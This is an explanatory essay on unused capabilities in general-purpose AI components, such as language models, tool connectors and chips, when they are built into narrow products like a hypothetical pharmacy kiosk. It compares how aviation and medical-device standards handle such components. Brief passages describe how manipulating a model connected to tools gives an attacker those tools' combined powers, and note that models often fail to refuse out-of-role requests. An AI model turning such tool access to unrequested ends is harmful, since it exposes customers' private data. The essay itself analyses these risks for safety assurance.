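# Latent capabilities in general-purpose components built into narrow AI products

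## What a latent capability is and where it comes from

A latent capability is something a component can do that the product containing it does not need. Such capabilities are common in AI products with a single narrow job, because firms usually build these products from parts that other firms designed for many jobs. For example, a bank's help desk and a warehouse's stock assistant may run on the same language model, which can also write software, translate Hungarian and argue about theology, though neither product needs these capabilities. The firm that sells each product still ships them, and has to decide how to assess and constrain them.

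A component is a reusable part made for many products: a model, a software library, a tool connector, a chip, a sensor or an actuator (a device that moves something, such as a motor). The supplier makes the component and sells or licenses it. The integrator builds components into a product and is responsible for it. The intended function is the written record of what the product is supposed to do.

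European law has close equivalents. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for digital products, counts both software and hardware as components. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 3*, a "downstream provider" is a firm that integrates an AI model into a system, whether it made the model itself or got it from another firm under contract. The "intended purpose" is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Both laws also cover some uses outside the intended purpose, which they call "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They define that misuse by what people or other systems are likely to do with the product, so the term doesn't cover a function that nobody would expect anyone to use.

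Whether a capability is latent depends on the product. Translation is latent in a stock assistant, which doesn't need it, but not in a phrasebook app, which exists to translate. The supplier may well advertise a latent capability, so it isn't necessarily hidden. In language models, though, capabilities that a product doesn't use are often undiscovered too. As *LLM Capability Limits* (2026) notes, different ways of prompting, steering or fine-tuning a model expose different fractions of its latent behaviour, so the model may be able to do more than an integrator sees in testing.

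In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy installs a kiosk that answers customers' questions about their repeat prescriptions and opens the one locker that holds their medicine. The integrator bought three components for it. A general-purpose language model reads customers' typed questions and writes the answers. A connector gives the model full read and write access to the pharmacy's email and calendar, although the kiosk only needs to look up collection dates in the calendar. A circuit board drives the locker's motor and happens to include a microphone.

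| Component | What the kiosk uses | What the kiosk leaves unused |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | Understanding questions about repeat prescriptions; wording the answers; issuing the command to open the locker | Writing software, translating, giving medical advice, imitating a person's writing style, and much else |
| Email-and-calendar connector | Reading collection dates in the calendar | Reading the mailbox; sending and deleting email; creating, changing and cancelling appointments |
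| Motor board | Driving the locker's motor | Recording sound through the microphone |

An engineer could use the suppliers' documentation to complete the rows for the connector and the board, but nobody can complete the row for the model.

### Why integrators buy general parts

Building narrow products from general-purpose components is fairly new in machine learning. Developers once engineered a separate pipeline for each application. Later they used the same kind of neural network for many applications, and then the same trained model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) called this convergence homogenization and noted that it gives strong leverage on many tasks but creates single points of failure.

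*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the best picture of what integrators do now. It reports interviews with 20 teams that run or pilot agents, which are systems in which a language model carries out a task in several steps using software tools. Seventeen of the 20 used closed models from commercial suppliers, and 14 used off-the-shelf models with no further training. One reason was that the running cost of even an expensive model was negligible compared with the wages of the doctors or senior engineers whose time it saved. Another was that fine-tuning takes a lot of work, which teams have to repeat when the supplier changes the model. Two teams said the general model already did everything they needed. The paper presents its counts as qualitative evidence rather than estimates of prevalence. The interviews date from 2025 and lean towards firms in the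 Americas, and the teams' reasons will probably hold for longer than the counts.

Whether a narrow task needs a general model is disputed. Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* that it mostly does not. They say an agent uses long prompts and careful context management to restrict a powerful general model to a small part of its skills, and that a small model fine-tuned for those prompts would do as well. They estimate that serving a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set in training) costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as serving one with 70 to 175 billion. *Exstill* (2026), a paper by chip designers, takes up the argument and cites the same group's estimate that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the large-model calls in three open agent frameworks.

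The opposing argument is that large models do better than small ones of the same generation across a wide range of language tasks, even when developers train the small model from scratch for the task. Some researchers also suspect that large models contain a "semantic hub", a mechanism that combines meaning from different languages and media, and that small models lack the capacity for one. If so, even a narrow job would benefit from a model's general understanding. Belcak and colleagues reply that these comparisons use the same architecture for both sizes, although small models do better with different designs. The comparisons also leave out the gains from fine-tuning and extra computation at run time, they argue. They add that a semantic hub would help little in a well-designed agent, which breaks its work into steps too simple to need much general understanding.

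That last reply is persuasive where the integrator controls the wording of each step, but the kiosk's integrator doesn't control how customers phrase their questions. A customer may ask whether "the little white ones for my heart" have come in, and the kiosk needs a good deal of ordinary English and some knowledge of medicines to answer with a date. The product therefore needs some of the model's breadth, and the integrator cannot treat all of it as surplus. Choosing a small model would not remove the surplus either. Much of the evidence that Belcak and colleagues give for small models is that they write code, call tools and reason about everyday situations roughly as well as much larger ones, so they too have many abilities that a pharmacy doesn't need.

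Economies of scale also favour general-purpose models. A supplier with thousands of customers can keep its machines busy more easily than a firm running one specialised model, which also has to hire people to maintain it. Belcak and colleagues partly accept this argument and consider the question open. The reasoning is simpler for connectors and circuit boards. One design that suits every buyer costs less than a separate design for each, so every buyer gets functions that only some wanted.

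### Three places where unused power sits

The kiosk's components differ in where the surplus is, and that affects what an integrator can do about it.

A language model's latent capabilities are in its weights, the parameters set by training. *Foundational values for foundation models* (2026) points out that a large pretrained model, put to one specific task, leaves much of its architecture under-used. Many of the under-used parts still activate but contribute nothing that matters to the answer, unlike "dead" neurons, which always output zero. An integrator therefore cannot remove an unwanted capability, such as discussing theology, by finding the parts that never activate and cutting them out. Most integrators instead write instructions, which leave the capabilities in place. *OffTopicEval* (2025), a test of 20 openly available models in single-purpose roles, found that they frequently failed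 to refuse requests outside the role.

Latent capabilities can also come from tools and access rights. Many products connect a model to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such links. Google's *MCP Reference* describes an MCP server, such as the kiosk's connector, as a proxy between the model and the service, and a tool as a function that the server makes available so that the model can act. A standard request returns every tool on a server with its specification, so the integrator can read the list, though it may be long. The official connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, had more than 90 tools when *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) examined it. The list can also grow after the product has shipped, because most host programs automatically accept new tools that the supplier adds. If an update adds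 a command to delete a whole code repository, the model gains that ability without the integrator's approval.

A tool can have more rights than its job requires, even when it looks modest. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to such systems, gives the example of an email-summary tool that can also send and delete mail. The kiosk's connector is a crude example of the same excess. Google's own connectors for its office software are finer-grained, with a separate server for each product, and the Gmail connector has separate rights for reading and composing mail. They also inherit the permissions of whoever signs in, so a connector that runs on the head pharmacist's account has much more access than one with its own account.

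Physical parts are the simplest of the three. The board's maker added a microphone because another customer wanted voice control. The microphone appears on the parts list, and a technician can disconnect it, which nobody can do to a skill in a model's weights. But a live microphone at a pharmacy counter picks up things that people would not put in an email.

Most of the danger comes from combinations, so assessing each place by itself would miss it. A model that can imitate the pharmacist's writing style is harmless until a connector can send what the model writes. With a microphone as well, the kiosk has everything it needs to overhear a conversation, summarise it and mail the summary to a stranger, though no single supplier sold that function. *MCP-38* describes the same effect for tools alone, where an attacker who manipulates the model gains the combined powers of all the tools connected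 to it.

### Faults, and the test of innocuity

A latent capability is a function that works as built but that the product does not need, which makes it different from a fault. If the motor board opens the locker without a command, the board has a fault and its supplier should fix it. If the kiosk emails one customer's prescriptions to another because somebody typed a request for them, the model and the connector have both worked as their makers intended, the model by following an instruction and the connector by delivering a message. Tests against the specification will pass because they check the functions that the product needs, and the supplier has no defect to repair. This distinction holds regardless of how often unused functions do harm when nobody set out to use them, which is an empirical question.

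Safety engineers in other industries have encountered the same distinction. Daw and Holloway, in *From Skepticism to Understanding*, cite the car industry's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which covers unintended behaviour in a system operating correctly within its design limits. Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, explains that aviation defines failure broadly enough to include any case where something does not do what people intended, even if the mistake lay in how they wrote the intention down.

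The Overarching Properties of that title are the work of a group that began with a workshop in December 2015, which the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored. Its members, from industry and government, wanted to boil down aviation's many assurance objectives to a few statements, and by April 2019 they had settled on three:

- Intent: the defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
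- Correctness: the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- Innocuity: any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact.

"Desired behaviour" covers what everyone with a say in the product needs from it, including regulators and safety analysts. The "defined intended behaviour" is the record of those needs, or the intended function. The "implementation" is what a firm seeks approval for. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment, which is the systematic study of what could go wrong, how serious it would be and whether the design can handle it. The working group proposes that a product with all three properties should be approved for use on an aircraft. Holloway acknowledges that nobody has conclusively shown the three to be enough,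 but adds that nobody has produced a counterexample either. His account explains the properties but is not official guidance.

Holloway gives two reasons for requiring innocuity, rather than banning anything extra, when a product does everything in its record and the record is right. First, developers make design decisions that create requirements nobody asked for at the outset, and someone has to check that these are safe. Second, a firm may want to reuse an existing item when only part of it serves a recorded need. A ban on extras would rule the item out, but innocuity lets the firm use it, provided the firm can show that the unneeded parts do not compromise the safety assessment.

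The kiosk could pass on intent and correctness and still fail on innocuity. Even if its record is flawless, its answers are accurate and the locker opens only for the right customer, the connector can still send the pharmacy's mail anywhere. The integrator may leave that function in, but must show that doing so is acceptable. Saying that it is never used is not enough.

The aviation test needs two adjustments before it fits a pharmacy kiosk. First, "unacceptable impact" has to include leaked medical records as well as physical injury. Daw and Holloway say that only a few phrases in the properties are specific to aviation and that other industries can adapt them easily, which seems right for this adjustment. The harder adjustment concerns the words "any part", because a language model's required and unrequired skills share the same weights, whereas an engineer can point to the part of a connector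 that the product does not require. Daw and Holloway do report an encouraging case, a neural network that monitors the health of an aircraft battery. A team established its innocuity even though gaps in the data kept them from fully demonstrating intent and correctness. But a network that estimates battery health has far fewer unrequired functions than the kiosk's model.

Holloway adds that the safety assessment must address the whole implementation. Where analysts cannot examine a portion directly, as with commercial off-the-shelf (COTS) components, they must identify limits on it. They also may not study the unneeded parts in isolation, since that would ignore how those parts interact with the needed ones. The properties do not include a method for deciding whether a product has them. The working group tried to write criteria for this, found in case studies in 2018 that the criteria fell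 short, and began asking applicants for an explicit argument instead.

An integrator can meet the standard of innocuity in more than one way, and engineers in different fields favour different ways. In the avionics view, the integrator must account for every function in a component, used or unused, including deactivated code that is present by design but should never run. In the medical-device view, the risk of the product's intended use determines how much evidence a component needs, even when it is software of unknown provenance (SOUP), whose development records are missing or inadequate. In the containment view, the integrator assumes the component can't be trusted, surrounds it with software that checks its inputs and outputs, and sets boundaries that limit how far its actions can reach. In the least-privilege view, the integrator leaves the component as it is and grants it only the tools,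 sensors and actuators that the task needs. In the narrowing view, the integrator modifies the model itself to try to ensure that it can't or won't do anything outside its task.

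## The avionics view: account for every function, used or unused

Aviation engineers take the most demanding approach to unused functions. The integrator must identify every function in a component, including those the product will never use, because showing that a function does no harm requires knowing what it does, what could trigger it and what it can affect. The integrator can then leave each function in place, switch it off or remove it, but must be able to defend the choice.

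A clean test record does not remove the need to account for every function. A worn motor jams one locker while the others keep working, and engineers can estimate how often that will happen. But an unidentified function in a program or a chip is in every copy, and every copy will run it under the right conditions. If nothing has gone wrong so far, those conditions may not have occurred yet. Looking for unexplained functions also sometimes turns up one that meets a real need somebody forgot to write down.

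How much work this takes depends on the worst that could happen if a function failed. Safety engineers use that to give each function on an aircraft a design assurance level. A Level A failure could be catastrophic, typically with the loss of the aircraft. A Level B failure could kill or seriously injure a few of the people on board, and a Level C failure could injure people or badly overload the crew. Level D failures are minor, and Level E failures have no effect on safety. Aviation software developers follow DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the US industry body RTCA, which has 71 objectives at Level A, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D.

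### Finding code that nobody asked for

Under DO-178C, extraneous code is any code that traces to no requirement. Dead code is extraneous code that a mistake left behind and that cannot run in any operational configuration. Deactivated code traces to a requirement, but its designers intend it to run only in some configurations or not at all. For example, a firm might sell one program for three types of aircraft and use a wiring pin to select the functions for each.

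| Kind of code | Traces to a requirement? | Can it run in operation? | What the developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead code | No | No | Remove it, assess the effect of removing it and repeat tests where necessary |
| Other extraneous code, such as an old routine whose requirement somebody deleted | No | Possibly | The same |
| Deactivated code that should never run | Yes | Only by accident | Show by analysis and testing that they have blocked, isolated or eliminated every way of running it by accident |
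| Deactivated code for other configurations | Yes | In those configurations | Test it in those configurations and show that it is off in the rest |

Tracing is the simpler way to find such code. Developers link each requirement to the code that implements it, then check the code for parts with no link. Suppose the kiosk's integrator reuses a parcel firm's locker program, which has a routine that opens every door at once for emptying the lockers at closing time. The pharmacy has no such requirement, so the routine has no link. The developers must either remove the routine or write a requirement that covers it and make sure it stays off.

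Structural coverage analysis catches what people miss when they trace code to requirements. Testers write their tests from the requirements alone, and a tool records which parts of the code run. No pharmacy test opens every door, so the routine that does this never runs and shows up as a gap. A gap can also mean that the testers forgot a case or that a requirement is missing, so the developers have to find the cause before they delete anything.

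The measure becomes finer as the level rises. At Level C the tests must run every statement. At Level B they must also take every decision both ways, and at Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Level A can therefore expose an addition as small as one condition. Suppose the program opens a locker if the customer's identity matches and the prescription is ready, or if a service key is present, but the requirements do not include a service key. Tests of the two legitimate conditions will run the statement that opens the locker and take the decision both ways, so the analysis finds no gap at Level B or C. It finds one at Level A, because no test based on the requirements shows the service key changing the outcome.

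Coverage analysis detects only code that the tests fail to run. If an unwanted function shares its code with a wanted one, testing the wanted function runs that code, so the analysis shows no gap.

### Commercial chips

Developers can only trace code they can see, and makers of commercial chips seldom share their designs. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) covers these chips in advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). The circular is not law, but a firm that chooses to use it should follow every part that applies, unless the FAA accepts a deviation. It supplements DO-254, a hardware standard from 2000. Since then, the FAA explains, manufacturers have moved functions from separate components onto single chips, where engineers can no longer reach the connections between them for testing.

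The integrator first decides whether a chip is complex. A chip is complex if it has several functional elements that can interact, offers a significant number of modes, and lets the user configure its functions so that data takes different routes. It is also complex if it contains advanced processing, such as several processor cores. The integrator must count all the chip's functions, including those it doesn't plan to use, so a multicore chip is complex even if the firm needs only its motor timer. The FAA considers it impractical to verify every configuration of such a chip completely, and difficult to identify all its potential failures.

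For a complex chip, the firm needs a process for selecting, qualifying and tracking components, with access to the manufacturer's data sheets, change notices and errata (lists of known faults). At Levels A and B, the firm must also consider how mature the chip is. Wide use and well-documented errata make a chip more acceptable because they lower the risk of an unintended function. The firm assesses the errata relevant to its use of the chip and verifies a mitigation for each. It also identifies how the functions it uses could fail and gives the results to the people doing the safety assessment. It needs further evidence if it runs the chip outside the manufacturer's limits or changes the chip's built-in instructions.

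The firm's record of how it has configured the chip must also identify the unused functions, how the firm deactivates them (inside or outside the chip) and how it controls accidental activation. The record also covers resets and power-on settings, which matter because a restart could re-enable a disabled function.

Two objectives then apply in full only at Levels A and B. Under COTS-7, the firm must show that the unused functions do not compromise the integrity or availability of the used ones. The FAA recommends deactivating the unused functions by an effective, verified means "when available", which allows for chips that have no way to turn them off. COTS-8 covers critical configuration settings, meaning those that could stop the hardware from doing its job if they changed by accident. The firm must develop and verify a way to handle such a change, whether in the hardware, in software or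 elsewhere in the system.

An integrator could do most of this for the kiosk. Suppose the microphone feeds an audio input on the motor board's main chip. The integrator would list the input as unused, record how they disabled it, and check that it stays off after a power cut. But COTS-7 only protects the functions that the product uses, so a microphone could record customers all day and still satisfy it, as long as it didn't disturb the motor. Avionics engineers mainly worry that an idle function will interfere with a vital one. A pharmacy must also consider what the idle function does to customers, so its integrator can use the FAA's method but needs the wider test of innocuity to judge the results.

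The same method suits the email-and-calendar connector because the integrator can list its tools. The integrator can record which ones the kiosk uses, switch off the rest and treat the list as a critical setting. If the supplier then adds a tool for forwarding mail, the integrator's component management should catch the change before the kiosk accepts it.

The guidance is stricter for purchased circuit designs, which a firm builds into its own chip. The firm should choose a design only if the documentation lets it understand all the functions, modes and behaviour. It must test at least the functions it uses and ensure that the unused ones are off and do not interfere. Under objective IP-6, it must also write requirements for deactivating or disabling the unused functions, so that developers trace and test the deactivation as part of the ordinary process. The guidance is probably stricter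 here because a firm can decide how to connect and configure a design in its own chip, but has to accept a finished chip as supplied.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed its version of the guidance jointly with the FAA. That version, *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020), is also optional, but a firm that takes another route must show an equivalent level of safety and get the agency's approval.

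### What qualification covers

A supplier may describe a chip as "qualified". The FAA, following an electronics standard, defines qualification as demonstrating that a component can meet its application specification in all the required conditions and environments. The manufacturer normally does this for its intended market, such as consumer goods or cars. Qualification therefore does not show that a particular buyer can safely leave some of the chip's functions unused.

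Qualifying a software tool means establishing whether a firm can trust its output without checking it. A design tool might put an error into the product, and a verification tool might fail to detect one. If the firm checks the output completely and independently, it need not qualify the tool. Otherwise it may need evidence about the tool itself, depending on what the tool does and the level of the hardware. The FAA lets a firm use a tool's history to fill some gaps in that evidence, but does not accept history alone for a design tool.

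EASA (2026) takes the same approach to AI tools in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. A tool may not need qualification if people or other systems fully and independently verify its output. If a firm relies on the output without such checks in a safety-related activity, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical products, lists a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

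Under this approach, a firm could use a general language model to help write the locker program and ignore the model's knowledge of theology, as long as it checked all the code. The model inside the kiosk is a different case, because its answers go straight to customers.

### What European regulators ask of trained models

EASA has extended the demand about unused functions to trained models, though not yet in binding rules. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, sets out the objectives the agency expects to use in future approvals. The paper covers firms that want to build in an open-source or commercial model trained by someone else.

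Such a firm first assesses the impact of reusing the model, under objective RU-01. It compares the model's intended behaviour, performance and operational design domain (the conditions in which it should work) with those the new product needs. It also checks that the documentation is adequate and that the licence allows the use. For an off-the-shelf model, RU-02 adds an analysis of the model's functions to confirm that they suit the product's requirements and architecture.

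Under RU-03, which deals directly with latent capabilities, the firm should analyse any functions of the off-the-shelf model that it will not use, and prepare to deactivate them. EASA gives the example of a firm that uses only some of a complex model's functions, and concludes that "all unused functionalities should be deactivated". This goes further than COTS-7, in which the FAA merely recommends deactivation where a chip allows it.

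RU-02 and RU-03 also apply to a model that a firm trains further. If the kiosk's integrator fine-tuned a general language model on pharmacy conversations, it would still have to account for what the original model could do.

EASA also lets the firm rely on the supplier's documentation for several objectives about how developers trained the model. If the documentation is inadequate, the firm has to meet those objectives itself. That would be hard for an integrator that rents a closed model, because it has no access to the training data or process.

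EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 in June and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and knowledge, and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters, the draft also includes large language models and allows for off-the-shelf ones, with strict limits on how critical their tasks can be and careful evaluation of their performance beforehand. In September, EASA still described Issue 03 as a proposal.

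Formal rules for a model like the kiosk's are further away. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised machine learning, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It excludes generative AI (which includes language models), reinforcement learning, and knowledge-based and hybrid systems, all of which EASA intends to add later.

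In 2021, a joint industry group from the European body EUROCAE and the engineering society SAE published a statement of concerns about AI in aircraft systems. It has since been preparing its own standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which was still unpublished in June 2026, when ELISA gave the end of the year as the planned date.

### A model has no list of functions

The main objection to the avionics view is that nobody can apply RU-03 to a language model. The integrator would need a list of the model's functions and a switch for each. It has neither because a model acquires its skills in training, unlike a chip, whose functions engineers design one at a time.

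The methods for finding unrequested code do not help either. Whatever a customer types, the kiosk runs the same fairly short program, which multiplies numbers by the model's weights. The first few tests will cover nearly all of that program, so coverage analysis will not reveal that the model can write software. Developers also cannot trace the weights to requirements, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement about repeat prescriptions. The unwanted skills most resemble extraneous code, but developers cannot remove them as DO-178C requires, because the wanted skills use the same weights.

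EASA recognises part of this difficulty. It accepts in its conference paper that developers may be unable to describe a trained system's behaviour fully through requirements, and in its concept paper that its assurance process may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough. It offers no method for meeting RU-03 alongside the objective. More generally, Werner (2026) notes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA does not specify which tools and processes developers should use.

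RU-03 is more workable for models with separate outputs. If a firm buys a vision model that labels aircraft, birds and vehicles but needs only the aircraft labels, it can disconnect the other two outputs and check that nothing downstream receives them. Many of the models that aviation firms want to use have separate outputs, so the objection applies mainly to general-purpose language models.

Defenders of the view could fairly reply that it doesn't require perfect knowledge, since aviation already accepts complex parts that nobody can verify completely. The FAA acknowledges this about chips, and asks for a record of the configuration, attention to errata and protection for the functions that matter. But a language model's user, unlike a chip's user, doesn't know which functions have not been fully tested.

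When EASA cannot trace every behaviour to a requirement, it defines the conditions of use. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the operating domain in the draft Issue 03 as a "proxy" for traceability, because developers can show that an output arose within the conditions they declared. Werner's framework first defines how people will use the system and its operating domain, then breaks the system's job into functions and derives the conditions for the model from those functions. In Issue 02, EASA also expects the system to monitor whether its inputs stay within the declared limits and its outputs within performance limits.

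This works well when the conditions are measurable. A camera that guides aircraft to a runway is designed for a range of distances, angles and light levels, and a monitor can detect when conditions fall outside that range. A limit such as "questions about repeat prescriptions" can't be measured this way, because a customer can ask about a repeat prescription and request medical advice in the same sentence. The integrator would probably need another language model to tell the two apart, and would then have to account for that model too.

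A more promising reply for the kiosk is to list the model's possible effects instead of its skills. The model can affect the world only by displaying text, commanding the locker and using the connector, and an engineer can list all of those channels. The FAA's guidance is compatible with this approach because it lets a firm deactivate a chip's function by external means and verify the result at the equipment level. The model's ability to write software has no effect if nothing in the kiosk will run that software. The argument depends on every other channel staying closed, so the integrator has to verify each closure and check it again after every update.

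Defenders can also accept the objection and conclude that a component nobody can account for should not do a critical job. The limits on language models in the draft Issue 03 are consistent with this. The kiosk's integrator could apply this principle by having a small conventional program check the customer's identity and the prescription before the motor moves. Developers can trace every line of that program. If a sound partition separated the model from the program, the model could send a request to open a locker but could not open one by itself.

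The text on the screen is harder to deal with. A customer who has missed a dose may ask whether to take two tablets tonight, and the kiosk's answer could hurt them. Medical advice is an unused function here, but the integrator cannot close the channel that carries it, because the same channel carries the collection dates. The integrator could restrict the model to a fixed set of approved sentences and test every one. The model could still understand loosely worded questions, but it could no longer word its own answers, which is part of what the firm bought it for.

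## The medical-device view: judge the component by the risk of its intended use

Makers of medical devices first work out how the product could injure someone, whether through its intended use or foreseeable misuse. They then study each component only as far as it could contribute to such an injury. A firm that builds an infusion pump on a commercial operating system must make sure that nothing in that system can cause the pump to deliver the wrong dose, but it does not have to document everything the system can do.

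The best argument for this approach is that a product has far fewer ways to hurt people than a general component has capabilities. An engineer can list the main ways the kiosk could injure a customer, even though nobody can list all the skills of its language model. The kiosk could release somebody else's medicine, fail to release medicine the customer needs, or display bad advice. The engineer can then design a safeguard against each outcome without knowing which skill or fault might cause it. Engineers can also use their time to test parts that affect customers' safety, such as the locker, instead of finding out what the model knows about theology.

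### IEC 62304 and its safety classes

The main international standard for medical-device software is IEC 62304, which the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in 2006 and amended in 2015. It covers how firms develop, maintain and change the software, and relies on ISO 14971 for managing the risks of the whole device. *The illustrated guide to medical device software development and IEC 62304*, by Kaestner, who helped draft the standard, explains that the required work depends on how severe an injury the software could contribute to. Class A software cannot injure anyone, class B software could contribute to a non-serious injury, and class C software could contribute to a serious injury or a death. (Aviation uses the opposite order, with Level A the most dangerous.) Developers must verify each software unit in classes B and C, but only class C requires a detailed design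 document.

To find the class, the manufacturer lists the hazardous situations that a software failure could cause. It then drops any that safeguards outside the software make acceptably unlikely or mild. The worst injury that the remaining situations could cause determines the class.

The probability of harm is P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that the situation then injures someone. Kaestner considers it nearly impossible to estimate how often software will fail, so for classification the manufacturer assumes a 100 percent probability of failure. The manufacturer can still argue that a failure would rarely lead to an injury.

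Safeguards inside the software do not lower the class, because software can always fail. So the kiosk's integrator could not avoid class C by instructing the model to be careful with the lockers. A separate barcode reader that kept each locker bolted until the customer's card matched the bag inside might lower the class, because it would still work if the kiosk's software failed.

### What the standard asks about bought-in software

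The standard's definition of SOUP includes not only software with poor records but also any generally available software item not developed for use in a medical device, so a well-documented commercial language model would still be SOUP. Kaestner gives operating systems, databases and code libraries as examples. The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), adds that a manufacturer cannot claim a device's whole software system as SOUP. A firm that adds a small amount of its own software around another company's model still has to develop the resulting system under the standard.

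The manufacturer has four main duties for a SOUP component:

- State what the component must do in this device, how well it must do it, and what hardware and software it needs to run.
- Review the supplier's published list of anomalies for any that could lead to a hazardous situation.
- Segregate the component from other software where the control of a risk depends on it.
- Record the component's exact version and control any change to it.

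None of these duties requires a list of functions that the device does not use. An integrator could meet most of them for a language model, though version control is harder when the supplier hosts the model and can change it. The anomaly list is difficult because a general model has no agreed specification against which to identify bugs, as a database does. For example, the ability to suggest a dose is a hazard in the kiosk but a selling point in other products.

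### The second edition and AI

The IEC has not yet published a second edition. An earlier attempt stalled because the parties could not agree, and a new draft in 2025 drew nearly 1,500 comments. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, which follows medical-device regulation, reported that the working group planned to issue another committee draft within weeks. The institute expected a final draft no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029.

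The new edition will cover health software in general, so it could apply to the kiosk. The kiosk is probably not a medical device at present, because telling people when to collect their tablets is neither diagnosis nor treatment. Kaestner and Furlong write in *What to expect in the next revision of IEC 62304* that two levels of "process rigour" will replace the three classes. Software will qualify for the lower level if it is very unlikely to contribute to harm or if the harm would be negligible. Manufacturers will still have to assume that the software contains defects, but they may argue that those defects seldom cause failures.

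The drafters plan to include some requirements for planning AI work and an annex of guidance, but Jama Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2* reports that they have deliberately kept AI from becoming a significant part of the standard. The draft scope on the British standards body BSI's project page, *Medical device software*, includes health software that uses AI but excludes the validation of its "emergent characteristics or functionality". That exclusion covers most of what someone using this approach would need to know about a language model's latent capabilities.

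The draft refers users to other standards for AI-specific issues, but those standards do not yet cover these issues fully. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), a guide to managing the risks of machine learning in devices, expressly excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI. Another draft, on testing AI-enabled devices, was open for public comment in Germany until 24 September, according to DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

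### How the FDA treats general components

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has its own term for most of what the standard calls SOUP. In FDA's *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), off-the-shelf software is a generally available component whose life cycle the device manufacturer does not fully control. The manufacturer gives up that control but remains responsible for the safety of the device. The guidance is not binding, and it asks manufacturers six questions about each component:

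1. What is it, and why does it suit this device?
2. What computer system does it need?
3. How will the manufacturer make sure that users install and configure it correctly?
4. What does it do in the device, and which other software does it connect to?
5. How does the manufacturer know that it works, and what defects does it have?
6. How will the manufacturer keep track of versions?

On the last point, the FDA would ideally like the device to check every program's version at startup and shut down safely if any version is wrong.

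The FDA expects more documentation if a flaw in a device's software could create a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before counting any safeguards. AI software that screens images for eye disease needs this extra documentation, but a phone-based aid for assessing mild concussion does not. For the riskier devices, the manufacturer should show that the component's developer used suitable methods and that the device can be kept working if the supplier changes or abandons the component. If the manufacturer cannot vouch for the developer's methods and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the component may be unsuitable. Suppliers can file confidential development records directly with the FDA, which would also suit the maker of a closed model.

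The risk file needs to cover only the functions that the device uses. But the FDA warns that general-purpose operating systems contain a lot of "excess functionality", which devices typically never use and which makes errors more likely. It notes that leaner operating systems exist, and asks how the design stops people from running unapproved programs such as games. It treats excess functions as a reason to choose a simpler component or lock the device down, and does not ask for a list of them.

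A second document, the FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020), covers products in which the agency reviews some functions but not others. An unreviewed function may have no medical purpose, may be exempt from review, or may carry so little risk that the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules. The manufacturer must still establish whether such a function affects the safety or effectiveness of a reviewed one and, if so, whether the effect could increase risk or worsen performance. One function typically affects another through shared memory, processors, data or screens, so the FDA recommends separating the functions as far as possible. The manufacturer must keep a record of the assessment even if it finds no effect.

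One of the FDA's examples is a phone app that looks for skin cancer in photographs of moles. The FDA evaluates tests that show whether the camera's pictures are good enough for the app and whether the phone has enough computing power, but it does not evaluate the phone or camera themselves. Nobody has to list the phone's unrelated functions, such as playing music or ordering groceries.

For cybersecurity, manufacturers should assume that somebody will use the unreviewed functions in a way that harms the reviewed ones, whether by accident or on purpose. This rule is useful for latent capabilities because manufacturers don't have to guess how likely anyone is to use them. But the FDA defines a function as a distinct purpose of the product, so imitating the pharmacist's writing style, which is not a purpose of the kiosk, would not count as one. An integrator who wanted to apply the guidance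 could follow the phone example by treating the whole model as one unreviewed function and asking what it could do to the rest of the kiosk.

The policy also lets a device reach the market with functions the FDA has never assessed. The agency intends to say so in the public summary of its decision.

### Where this differs from avionics

In both aviation and medicine, the amount of work depends on how severe the worst outcome could be, and firms are expected to identify a component's version and known defects. But under AC 20-152A, the record of a complex chip must also identify its unused functions and how the firm deactivates them, while a medical risk file can be complete without mentioning unused functions, as long as it covers every hazardous situation.

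A routine left over from the parcel firm's program can open every locker at once. An avionics engineer finds it by tracing the code to the requirements. A medical-device engineer may never find it, but has listed "a locker opens for the wrong person" as a hazard, assumed that the software will fail, and put a barcode reader on every bolt. Both approaches keep customers safe, but the medical one is cheaper and also protects against routines that tracing would miss.

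However, this approach depends heavily on the list of hazards. If the engineer never thinks of a hazard, later steps may not reveal it, whereas an inventory of functions might. The FDA's guidance on multiple functions defines a hazardous situation as one that can lead to physical injury or damage to health, so the process can miss privacy risks, as can the FAA's guidance on chips. Kaestner notes that IEC 62304 has little on security, and recommends a companion standard for it.

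### When the intended use will not stay fixed

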